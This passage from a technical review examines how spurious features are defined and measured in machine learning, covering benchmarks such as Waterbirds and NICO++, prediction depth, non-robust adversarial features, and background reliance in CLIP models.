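The scores on NICO++ are also noisy. Crossing 60 objects with six contexts gives 360 groups, and Yang and colleagues aimed for only 50 test images in each. One method scored 33.3% in the worst group with no variation between runs, which is impossible with exactly 50 images, so some groups must be smaller. Because the score is the minimum over hundreds of small groups, a few photographs can change how the methods rank.

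Yang and colleagues list NICO++ under imbalance and missing attributes rather than spurious correlation, because they removed every combination of object and context with fewer than 75 images from the training set. There is no particular reason to expect a method that ignores backgrounds well to succeed on it. This supports Bell and colleagues' conclusion that the benchmarks measure different things, though it makes the disagreement less surprising.

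### Three requirements and a statistic

Bell and colleagues then trained their own models on 11 benchmarks, two of which they had built as checks. They proposed three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- *ERM failure*: ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
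- *Convergent validity*: a benchmark should agree with others that test something similar, and disagree with those that test something else.

To apply the last requirement, they needed to know what each benchmark tests. Counting how often the attribute and the label occur together isn't enough, because it also matters how easily a model can recognise each of them. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the background labels, the labels would correlate as strongly as before, but no model could use the backgrounds. Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models:

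K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

X and Y are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group. M_ERM is a model trained in the ordinary way, and M_RW is the same kind of model trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and a landbird on land gets about 1.4. If M_RW gave a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.8 and M_ERM gave it 0.2, K for that photograph would be log 4, or about 1.4. A high K means the spurious correlation accounts for much of the group's difficulty, and a K near zero means reweighting makes little difference.

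The statistic behaved as intended when they altered Waterbirds. It rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Their results for seven of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Named attribute | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 2.39 | 23.61 |
| Waterbirds | Water or land | 1.32 | 12.65 |
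| Citybirds | City or countryside | 1.32 | 15.57 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Asia or Europe | 0.22 | 6.47 |
| ImageNetBG | None recorded | −0.01 | 0.65 |
| MNLI | Negation words | −0.15 | 10.81 |
| NICO++ | Context | −0.47 | 11.14 |

CelebA has a higher K than Waterbirds despite its weaker correlation, so K captures something that counting would miss. Citybirds, one of the two purpose-built benchmarks, follows the Waterbirds procedure with streets and farms as backgrounds and has the same K as Waterbirds. In the other, Animals vs. Plants, a simple classifier could not predict the region from the photographs, so a model should not be able to use the correlation. Yet ERM's accuracy varied by 6.47 points across the groups in Animals vs. Plants. A gap between groups can therefore exist without a shortcut, for example because the photographs in one group are harder to classify.

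Bell and colleagues concluded that ImageNetBG, which tests whether models can recognise objects on changed backgrounds, meets none of the requirements, and that MNLI and Animals vs. Plants lack convergent validity. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNetBG, so the methods treat each class as a group, and its nine classes are equally large in training. Reweighting then gives every image the same weight, which is just ordinary training, so K has to be close to zero however much the models rely on the background. The result shows that ImageNetBG can't rank methods that need group labels, but backgrounds may still matter in it.

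The low K for MNLI is also hard to interpret. K measures the benefit of reweighting, and Sagawa and colleagues had found that reweighting failed on MNLI while group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points. Group DRO also performed best on MNLI in Bell and colleagues' runs. When they recalculated K with group DRO in place of reweighting, the values across all their benchmarks hardly changed (the correlation was 0.97), so the choice of method may not explain the low K. Either way, methods designed for spurious correlations can evidently still help when K is below zero.

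The evidence for convergent validity is weaker than for the other two requirements. Waterbirds and Citybirds scored highest on it, but they contain the same birds and have the same group sizes, so they were likely to agree. Bell and colleagues also give no cut-offs for their tests. Results varied across methods by 2.16 points on ImageNetBG, which fails the test of discriminative power, and by 2.95 points on a benchmark of cats and dogs, which passes.

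They recommend calculating K for a new dataset and using the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. They tested this on eight datasets against choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks or over the valid ones. Choosing by closest K gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight. Its advantage was never more than 1.1 points, and on the cats and dogs dataset it was 7.7 points behind. LISA, which blends pairs of training examples, did best on Waterbirds in these runs, whereas DFR had led in the published results, so the top of the ranking isn't very stable even on one benchmark.

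The result for Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, may be more useful. Vision models do worse on the photographs from non-Western regions, but K is low, which suggests that spurious correlation isn't the main cause. A researcher who wants to close that gap might do better to address other causes.

### Reading a high score

High worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is good evidence that a model still classifies birds correctly when the background is misleading. It is much weaker evidence that the model relies on what makes a bird a waterbird, because the test removes only the correlation between the label and the background.

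Suppose photographers mostly took pictures of seabirds in bright, open light. That light would still show on the bird after it was cut out and pasted onto a new background, so a model could use it equally well on both backgrounds and would score high in all four groups. In effect, the benchmark treats everything except the named spurious attribute as core, and here that would include the lighting in the original photograph.

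Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they test only one attribute per dataset, and cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious attribute increased its reliance on another. A benchmark that labels only the first attribute would measure the reduced reliance on it but not the increased reliance on the other.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model is wrong when it predicts a given class. *Precision*, the share of those predictions that are correct, does. On CelebA, when the attributes were known, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.4%, but precision for the class where it was lowest fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. That class is presumably "blond", the rarer one, which would mean that over a third of the people the model labeled blond were not. Yang and colleagues describe a basic trade-off between the two measures, but in their own Waterbirds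 results DFR improved both.

Worst-group accuracy can also rise without anyone addressing the named attribute. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer on Waterbirds by ERM, starting from networks pretrained on other images. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.2% after pretraining on about a million labelled images and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs. More data wasn't always better, as models pretrained on up to 2.3 billion captioned images scored only about 40%. Although these figures are for older networks, they are a reason not to compare two methods by worst-group accuracy unless both start from the same network.

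### When the label is a number

Groups are easy to define when both the label and the attribute have a few distinct values. In *Shortcut to Nowhere*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to *regression*, where the target is a number such as a temperature or age. They divide the target's range into bins and define a group for each combination of bin and attribute value. The test set covers all combinations evenly, including some that may have no training examples.

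They acknowledge that these bins, unlike classes, are not a natural part of the task. The choice of bins affects which group counts as the worst. If a model predicts age badly only for people between 70 and 75, its worst-group error will be larger with five-year bins than with twenty-year bins.

Errors also follow a different pattern in regression than in classification. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict the angle of a rotated handwritten "2". Each background colour appeared mostly with one range of angles, and the model's error grew gradually as the angle moved away from the usual range for that colour. In a matching classification task with the same training proportions, the model was mostly either right or wrong for each unusual combination of digit and colour. Some rare combinations in the regression task were easy because the model had been trained on similar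 angles, so the size of a group doesn't predict how badly a model will do on it.

Xu and colleagues use this to refine reweighting. An example's weight depends on how many training examples have a similar target and the same attribute, and on the counts for attributes that behave similarly. The weight for a rare age in one group of faces can therefore take into account data from neighbouring ages and related groups.

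In their new benchmarks, whether an attribute counts as spurious depends largely on the researchers' decision to name it as such. In one, a model estimates the temperature from a photograph of the sky, and the spurious attribute is the identity of the webcam. In another, a model estimates the poverty level of an area from a satellite image, and the spurious attribute is the country. Both attributes would often remain useful for prediction after training, because the webcams stay in places with their own climates and some countries are poorer than others.

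In a third benchmark, the model predicts how long a computer program takes to run, and the spurious attribute is the programming language. But rewriting a program in another language can change its running time considerably, so the language is a core feature by the intervention criterion. It counts as spurious in the benchmark because the benchmark's author put it in the attribute column and balanced the test set. That may be reasonable if the model is meant to use the details of the code as well, but it is a decision about what the model should learn, which the running times alone don't justify.

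### Water in the attribute column

The water in the background of Waterbirds images is spurious because Sagawa and colleagues designed the benchmark that way. They named the background as the spurious attribute, decided how often it would match the bird, and removed the correlation from the test images. No result on the benchmark could show that they were wrong to call the background spurious, because a model that relies on it just gets a low score. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the background the label, the bird became the spurious feature in the same way.

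The label also depends partly on water. The birds classed as waterbirds are seabirds and waterfowl, and Barsbey and colleagues describe the core feature in Waterbirds as the bird's "natural habitat (water vs. land)". The water in a photograph of a mallard is spurious, even though mallards belong in the class because they live on water.

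## Judging features by how models learn them and whether people use them

Computing worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds requires a record of the background in every photograph. Most datasets have no such record, so some researchers look for other signs that a feature is spurious. They may suspect a feature because a network learns it unusually early, because a tiny change to the input can reverse it, or because no person would use it.

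### What a network learns first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and may never learn the complicated ones if the simple ones predict the label well. Researchers call this tendency *simplicity bias*. In the standard examples, the spurious feature is also the simpler one, since a patch of green is easier to detect than a cow.

Several methods therefore treat whatever a network learns early as spurious. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains a model briefly, then trains a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model has learned only that water means "waterbird", its mistakes will be the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. JTT can then find these rare groups without background labels for the training images.

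Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a spurious feature does damage only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Such a feature is *harmful* for a particular model if breaking the correlation would make the training labels harder for that model to predict, and *benign* otherwise.

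Suppose a model has to sort images of digits into even and odd. If every odd digit in training comes with a white patch, the model can learn to look for the patch. If instead every even digit has a composite number in the corner and every odd digit has a prime, the model will probably ignore the corner, because recognising primes is harder than reading the digit.

The same feature can harm one model but not another. In another of their examples, the white patch is at the bottom left of even digits and the bottom right of odd ones in the training images, but its position is random in the test images. A multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for each position in the image, learns to use the patch's position and does badly on the test. A Deep Sets model cuts the image into pieces, processes each piece separately and combines the results in a way that ignores their order. It can't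 distinguish left from right, so the patch does it no harm, but it presumably also loses information about how the strokes of a digit fit together.

### Prediction depth and usable information

Murali and colleagues measure how easy an image is for a network by its *prediction depth*. A deep network processes an image in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers find the 29 training images whose internal representations are most similar to that of the new image, and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label stays the same. If the labels in a five-layer network were cow, camel, cow, cow, cow, the depth would be 3.

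They tested their claim by stacking two small pictures, with the core feature at the bottom and the spurious one on top. Both predicted the label perfectly in training. They then blanked out the top picture and measured a ResNet-18's accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing. Each picture's average prediction depth is in brackets.

| Top picture (spurious) | Bottom picture (core) | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
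|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Aeroplane or car (6.8) | Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, with a white patch for one class (1.1) | Handwritten 0 or 1 (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network relied on whichever picture was easier. In the last row, the two depths are close and the results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 20 points), so the network seems to have relied on different features in different runs.

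The table also shows why ease of learning can't define a spurious feature. The handwritten digit is the easier feature in both the second and third rows, but it is spurious in one and core in the other. Someone still has to decide which feature a network should use, even when prediction depth helps us predict which one it will use.

A second measure is *usable information*. Ordinary information theory treats an encrypted photograph as no less informative than the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Usable information counts only what a given family of models can extract. For an input x with correct label y, it is

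log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y),

where the first probability comes from a model that sees the input and the second from one that sees a blank. Suppose two labels are equally common, so the second model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the first model gives the correct label 0.95, the photograph provides 0.93 bits of usable information. If it gives the correct label only 0.6, the photograph provides 0.26 bits.

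Murali and colleagues argue that a spurious feature that greatly lowers the average depth also increases the usable information. Their proof compares two bounds, but its stated assumptions don't quite guarantee that the bounds fall in the right order, so their measurements support the claim better. They compared two sets of chest X-rays with the same healthy patients. In one set, every patient with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, and in the other, none did. With the drains, the average depth in a 121-layer network was 53 rather than 75, and the network's remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis was about half as large. A network trained on the full collection had an AUC of 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.74 for patients without.

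They recommend checking prediction depths early in training, because the suspicious peaks appeared within the first two passes through the data. A peak at the first few layers isn't enough to identify a spurious feature, since a low depth would be normal for an easy task such as recognising handwritten digits. But radiologists find collapsed lungs difficult to diagnose, so a network that does it in a few layers is probably using something else. The researchers also needed heatmaps to see what the early layers were responding to, and someone had to recognise that it was a drain.

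### When core and spurious features develop together

JTT and similar methods need both a simple spurious feature and a period in training when the network has learned that feature and hardly anything else. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) show in *Complexity Matters* that there may be no such period.

Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One part of the string determines the core feature, which always matches the label. A separate part determines the spurious feature, which matches the label with probability λ. The researchers control the difficulty of each feature by choosing its formula:

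- A *parity* feature is the product of its numbers, x₁x₂x₃…, so changing any one of them reverses the answer.
- A *staircase* feature is +1 if x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … is at least zero, and −1 otherwise.

Parity is close to all or nothing, because knowing all but one of the numbers gives no information about their product. A staircase can be learned in steps, since x₁ alone gives some indication of the answer and each further term improves it. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more like real data.

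When the spurious feature was a parity of 4 numbers and the core feature a parity of 10, a small network learned the simpler spurious feature almost completely before it made progress on the core one. When the spurious feature was a staircase of 7 numbers and the core feature a staircase of 14, the network learned both at the same time, even though the spurious feature was again simpler.

This undermines methods that use an early model to find the minority group, meaning the examples where the spurious feature points to the wrong label. Qiu and colleagues tested JTT and a similar method called Spare. They measured how well each method's guess overlapped with the true minority group by dividing the number of examples in both by the number in either. On the staircases and on a harder set of stacked pictures, the best score stayed below 0.5. For two sets of 100 examples, that means fewer than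 67 in common. Giving extra weight to the guessed examples didn't improve worst-group accuracy. An early model that has partly learned both features presumably misclassifies many examples that are just difficult.

JTT and Spare found the minority group in the parity data, and Qiu and colleagues report that popular benchmarks, including Waterbirds, have similar learning dynamics. Success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will work when the spurious feature is nearly as complex as the core one.

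The results are more favourable to retraining only a network's last layer, as Kirichenko and colleagues do. In the string experiments, most neurons specialised in either the core or the spurious feature. The spurious neurons kept their weights after the network had learned the core feature, at least when the correlation was strong. Retraining the last layer on balanced data reduced their influence. This method doesn't depend on which feature the network learned first, but it works best with at least a few examples from each group, so someone has to identify the spurious attribute.

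Qiu and colleagues also complicate the idea of a benign feature. Once part of the network has learned the spurious feature, the training signal for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

4λ(1 − λ).

If the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time, the signal falls to 36% of its normal strength, and at 99% it falls to about 4%. With unlimited data, the network still learned the core feature eventually. But a spurious feature slowed learning even when it was almost as complex as the core one, and with limited data, slower learning led to worse results. "Harmful" and "benign" spurious features therefore seem to differ in degree rather than in kind. All these results come from setups where the two features never share any inputs, so they may not hold for photographs, where the lake may cover the duck's feet.

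### Features that a tiny change can reverse

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many of these alterations work by changing real but fragile patterns in the data.

In their framework, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

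E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

Here E means the average over the data. A feature is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A *useful, non-robust* feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A made-up example shows how such a feature can be attractive. Neck length averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint pixel pattern averages +0.1 for waterbirds and −0.1 for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both measurements follow bell curves, and the two classes are equally common. An invisible change to the photograph can shift either measurement by 0.2.

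| | Neck length | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Correlation after the worst change | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy after the worst change | 79% | 2% |

Nothing in ordinary training discourages a classifier from using the pattern, which is the better predictor. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Adversarial training, which minimises the loss after the worst allowed change to the input, would favour the neck.

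### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For example, they would alter a photograph of a dog very slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", though a person would still clearly see a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

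In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, the old label determined the new one, so every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
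| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest accuracies but is the strongest evidence. Its training images labeled things that look like dogs as cats, so a network that relied on what people can see would get ordinary dogs wrong. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much of what the network learned must have come from the tiny alterations, and the same patterns must also be present in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some visible information may have leaked into the alterations in the version with random labels.

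Features like these are hard to classify as core or spurious. They predict the label on new photographs from the same source, so they pass the standard test of generalisation, but they fail the intervention test because altering the faint pattern doesn't turn a dog into a cat. It is also hard to say whether they are part of the object, since a pattern in a dog's fur is arguably part of the dog. The Salient ImageNet survey probably didn't include such features, because Singla and Feizi wanted features that people could recognise and so took them from an adversarially trained network.

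"Non-robust" and "spurious" mean different things. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on which changes the adversary may make, and people choose changes that leave the image looking the same to them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon. A spurious feature such as a green pasture is highly robust by their definition, because no invisible change turns it into a desert.

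The definition also covers features that nobody had in mind. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) shows that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. In the bird example, we could add neck length to a large multiple of a faint pattern that has no relation to the label. The sum would still predict the label because it includes neck length, but a tiny change to the pattern could reverse the prediction.

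Ilyas and colleagues replied that their theory allows such mixtures but their experiment rules them out as an explanation. If mixtures were the explanation, altering the photographs would change only the useless part and leave the neck with the wrong label, so a network trained on those images would fail on ordinary ones. This is a good defence of the experiment, but the definition is still too broad, and Goh considers finding a better one an open problem.

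Some adversarial examples may not involve useful features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them separately from examples that exploit non-robust features.

### Lens flares and unfamiliar patterns

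*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) warns against concluding too quickly that a feature is a real property of cats or dogs that people can't see just because it predicts the label on new data. Some of these features may be real but available only to "alien" perception, while others may be artefacts of deep learning.

One of Buckner's comparisons is with lens flare, the bright spots that appear in a photograph when light scatters inside the camera. The spots help us work out where the sun was, but they were not in the scene. Another is the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear beside a sharp jump when someone approximates a signal by adding up a limited number of smooth waves. The ripples reliably mark the jump, but they are not in the original signal. Both artefacts are useful for prediction, but a scientist would be wrong to take them for part of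 the world.

The mislabelled images are strong evidence that the alterations don't exploit accidents of one training set, because the features worked on new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also found that networks with different architectures could learn from images altered to fool a ResNet-50, and that the architectures that learned most from them were also the easiest to fool with the same alterations. The alterations are therefore unlikely to exploit a quirk of a single network. But all of them were deep networks and could share a flaw, so these results don't establish which kind of feature the networks learned.

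For someone who only wants accurate predictions, an artefact seems as good as any other clue as long as the conditions that produce it stay the same. Its past success is a poor reason to trust it when those conditions change, or to publish it as a discovery about dogs. Buckner also notes in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that attacks don't have to be subtle. Cleaning up or rotating an image defeated some early attacks, but researchers then found more resilient ones that used nonsense images or added meaningless swatches to normal images.

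### Shape, texture and human vision

The remaining criterion is whether a person would use the feature. Bell and Wang illustrate it with a 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. The researchers made images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard convolutional networks mostly answered "elephant". Training on images with altered textures made a network rely more on shape and improved its accuracy and robustness.

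Those networks are now old, and newer models often have different architectures and far more training data, so the size of the gap in 2019 is weak evidence about models in 2026. The experiment still illustrates the criterion well, because the criterion classifies texture differently from some of the earlier ones. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, so its texture is core if we ask what belongs to the object. The texture also generalises well, since real elephants nearly always have it. The objection to it under this criterion is that people rely on it less.

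Even that depends on the task. To tell a leopard from a jaguar, people look closely at the coat's pattern. In their later paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues wrote that a rule that ignores shape fails to capture object recognition "as it is understood for human vision". That qualification matters because identifying a species from a scrap of fur is a different task.

"What people use" is also ambiguous. It could mean the features that change people's answers or the ones people would give as their reasons. Bell and Wang add that some researchers also want the model's internal mechanism to resemble a person's. A brain and a computer can't be identical inside, so this would require a list of the mental steps people go through, and no complete list exists. Bell and Wang argue that without one, almost any model could count as either human-like or spurious.

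The objection that people differ seems stronger for some features than for others. As Bell and Wang say, differences between societies don't show that people have nothing in common. It is hard to imagine a society where people think a duck stops being a duck when it leaves the lake. Expertise may matter more than culture. An experienced birdwatcher will use a bird's posture, flight and habitat, while a beginner may look only for a beak.

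The other objection, that developers may want a system to notice what people miss, is a serious problem for human-likeness as a definition. Radiologists use neither an undiscovered sign of pneumonia nor a hospital's metal token to make a diagnosis, so the criterion can't separate the two. To tell them apart, we would have to test whether each feature still works at other hospitals and find out how it relates to the lungs. A feature that no person uses is worth investigating, but it isn't necessarily spurious.

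### A lake in the first layer

In an experiment close to our test case, Murali and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cows from birds in photographs from NICO++, where 90% of the training images showed cows on grass or birds on water. Prediction depths peaked at the first layer, and heatmaps for that layer mostly highlighted the background. The network's accuracy was 97.2% in training and 59.9% on test images with the pattern reversed. Training on equal numbers of each combination of animal and background raised accuracy on the reversed images to 80.2%.

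By their definition, the water is therefore a harmful spurious feature for this network. The network didn't rely on the background alone, or it would have done much worse than guessing on the reversed images. If the researchers had used the background as the label, an early peak would have been a sign that the network was learning the right feature.

The test of tiny changes gives a different result. In the Waterbirds training data, water is a robustly useful feature, just as the bird's shape is, because a lake is large and easy to see, and no invisible change to the pixels turns it into a forest. A particular network might detect the lake through some fragile pattern, but that would be a fault in how it detects water, and water would still be just as good a clue.

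Whether relying on a feature is human-like can depend on the viewing conditions. Most people who saw a duck clearly would name the bird without needing the lake, so a model that changed its answer with the background would not be behaving like them. In fog, an experienced birdwatcher would use the lake and readily cite it as a reason, so a model that ignored the water would be less human-like than one that used it.

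## Captions, answers and rewards as targets

Each benchmark for worst-group accuracy has one target, such as the type of bird, so a feature is core or spurious for the whole dataset. Many newer models learn from captions, answers to questions, or people's ratings of answers, where the target can be almost any text. The caption "a duck on a pond" names the background, so the pond is core for the caption but spurious for the label "duck". For the caption "a man holding a tench", both the man and the fish would be core.

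### What CLIP learns from a caption

CLIP, the model that learns to match images with captions, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and the model scores the pair by how similar the lists are. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) describes the training as maximising the agreement between each image and its own caption, over millions of pairs. The training is *contrastive*, which means that it also pushes down the scores of mismatched pairs. In a simplified version that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analyse, the main part of the loss is the average of

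sᵢⱼ − sᵢᵢ, over every image i and every caption j that belongs to another image,

where sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with caption j.

Suppose the captions are "a duck on a pond" and "a hen in a yard". CLIP can match them to their photographs by using either the bird or the background. If we add "a duck in a yard", it has to use both to match all three. The pond is part of the caption CLIP has to match, whereas a classifier with the label "duck" can use it only as a clue to the bird.

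To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user compares it with prompts such as "a photo of a duck" and "a photo of a hen" and picks the one with the highest score. These prompts don't mention a background, so ideally a pond in the photograph would not affect the result. To see how it might, we can imagine that CLIP represents the photograph and each prompt with just two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background. The score is then the product of the two bird numbers plus the product of the two background numbers.

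| Photograph | Scores if "duck" is (1, 0) and "hen" is (−1, 0) | Scores if "duck" is (1, 1.2) and "hen" is (−1, −1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on a pond (1, 1) | Duck 1, hen −1 | Duck 2.2, hen −2.2 |
| Duck in a yard (1, −1) | Duck 1, hen −1 | Duck −0.2, hen 0.2 |

In the last column, the model associates the word "duck" with ponds and labels the duck in the yard a hen. The photographs have the same numbers in both columns, so the mistake comes from what the model matches with the word. *RaVL* (2024) accordingly treats a spurious correlation in such models as a link between an image feature and an attribute in the text.

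One might hope that captions that mention the pond would prevent this, because the model could then associate the pond with "pond" instead of "duck". *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) suggests otherwise. For a simplified model, the paper derives the accuracy on images whose background points to the wrong label as approximately

1 − Φ( (2p − 2 − π²σ²) / √((1 + π²σ²)²σ² + (2p − 1)²τ²) ).

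Here p is how often the background matches the label in training, σ and τ are the spreads of the core and background features, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The variable π runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in the core feature the captions describe. With p = 0.95, σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the accuracy is about 54% when π is 0 and 70% when π is 1. The formula has no term for how fully the captions describe the background, so describing the duck's plumage should help more than describing the pond.

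Wang, Lin and colleagues gave each of nine object classes its own background colour in 80% of the training images, then fine-tuned CLIP on captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. With either kind of caption, the models were about as vulnerable to new background colours as models with ordinary supervised training. All the captions followed a fixed template, so the experiment is weak evidence about the more varied captions on the web.

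### Polar bears on grass

To test CLIP on real photographs, Wang, Lin and colleagues built CounterAnimal from pictures on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs, and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The finished dataset has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

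The table shows the average results for some of the models tested. LAION and DataComp are collections of captioned images, and DataComp is more carefully filtered.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
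| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

Larger models and better-filtered data were associated with smaller drops, while more data of the same kind made little difference. Wang, Lin and colleagues also report that ImageNet classifiers are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. This holds for their test, but they chose its backgrounds based on a CLIP model's failures. They themselves argue that earlier tests made CLIP look robust because researchers had designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

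The drops may not come from the backgrounds at all. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined which parts of each photograph a CLIP model used. They grouped similar image patches, blocked the model's access to one group at a time, and measured how much the score fell. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the regions that mattered overlapped mainly with the background.

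The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the mistakes on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard photographs were background-driven. Such mistakes affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they explain roughly 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was much more common. The two groups also differed in other ways, including the flamingos' poses.

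This is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to reliance on backgrounds, but the method may undercount their effect. It puts each mistake into a single category, and a background could change a close decision between a jaguar and a cheetah even if most of the score came from the animal.

Agarwal and colleagues also took a more direct approach, using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, and the share of its mistakes caused by the background rose to 15.6%. Flaws in the edited images may account for some of the drop. When they also changed the object's size, accuracy fell further for all 18 models they tested, and backgrounds caused a larger share of the mistakes (50.7% for one model). A person who could barely make out an object would probably also rely more on its surroundings.

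CLIP's representations usually contain the information needed to classify images more accurately. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it correctly classified only about 42% of spiders on a beach. The paper attributes the errors to how CLIP uses its features rather than to a lack of good ones. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) similarly found that a simple linear classifier could extract the core features from CLIP's image representations.

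*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses CounterAnimal for a harder test of such classifiers. The training photographs show two similar birds, such as the ptarmigan and the prairie chicken, each on only one background, and most of the test photographs swap the backgrounds. If every ptarmigan is on snow, the training images don't determine whether the task is to recognise birds or snow. A model that knows the word "ptarmigan" could use it to tell that the task is to recognise birds, but a classifier trained only on image representations and numbered classes can't.

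Some image features are hard to classify as core or spurious even when we know the prompt. *From What to How* (2025) identifies over 220 failures of CLIP models, including confusion over words with two meanings, such as "crane", and over writing in the picture. CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual correlations but much worse with ambiguous words and writing. Captions often repeat the words on a sign, so reading the sign is a sensible way to match an image to its caption. But reading can mislead a model when the task is to identify an object, such as a mug with "duck" printed on it.

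### How SpuriVerse collects its correlations

When a model answers questions about images, each question is a new task. A lake in the image is relevant to "Where is this person?" but may be misleading for "Is this person wet?" Nobody can list the spurious attribute for every possible question, so *Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts with mistakes that models make.

GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. The researchers then asked GPT-4o which of these mistakes came from spurious correlations and which features had misled it. This left 1,717 candidates. Two team members reviewed them, corrected the proposed features where necessary, and kept 194.

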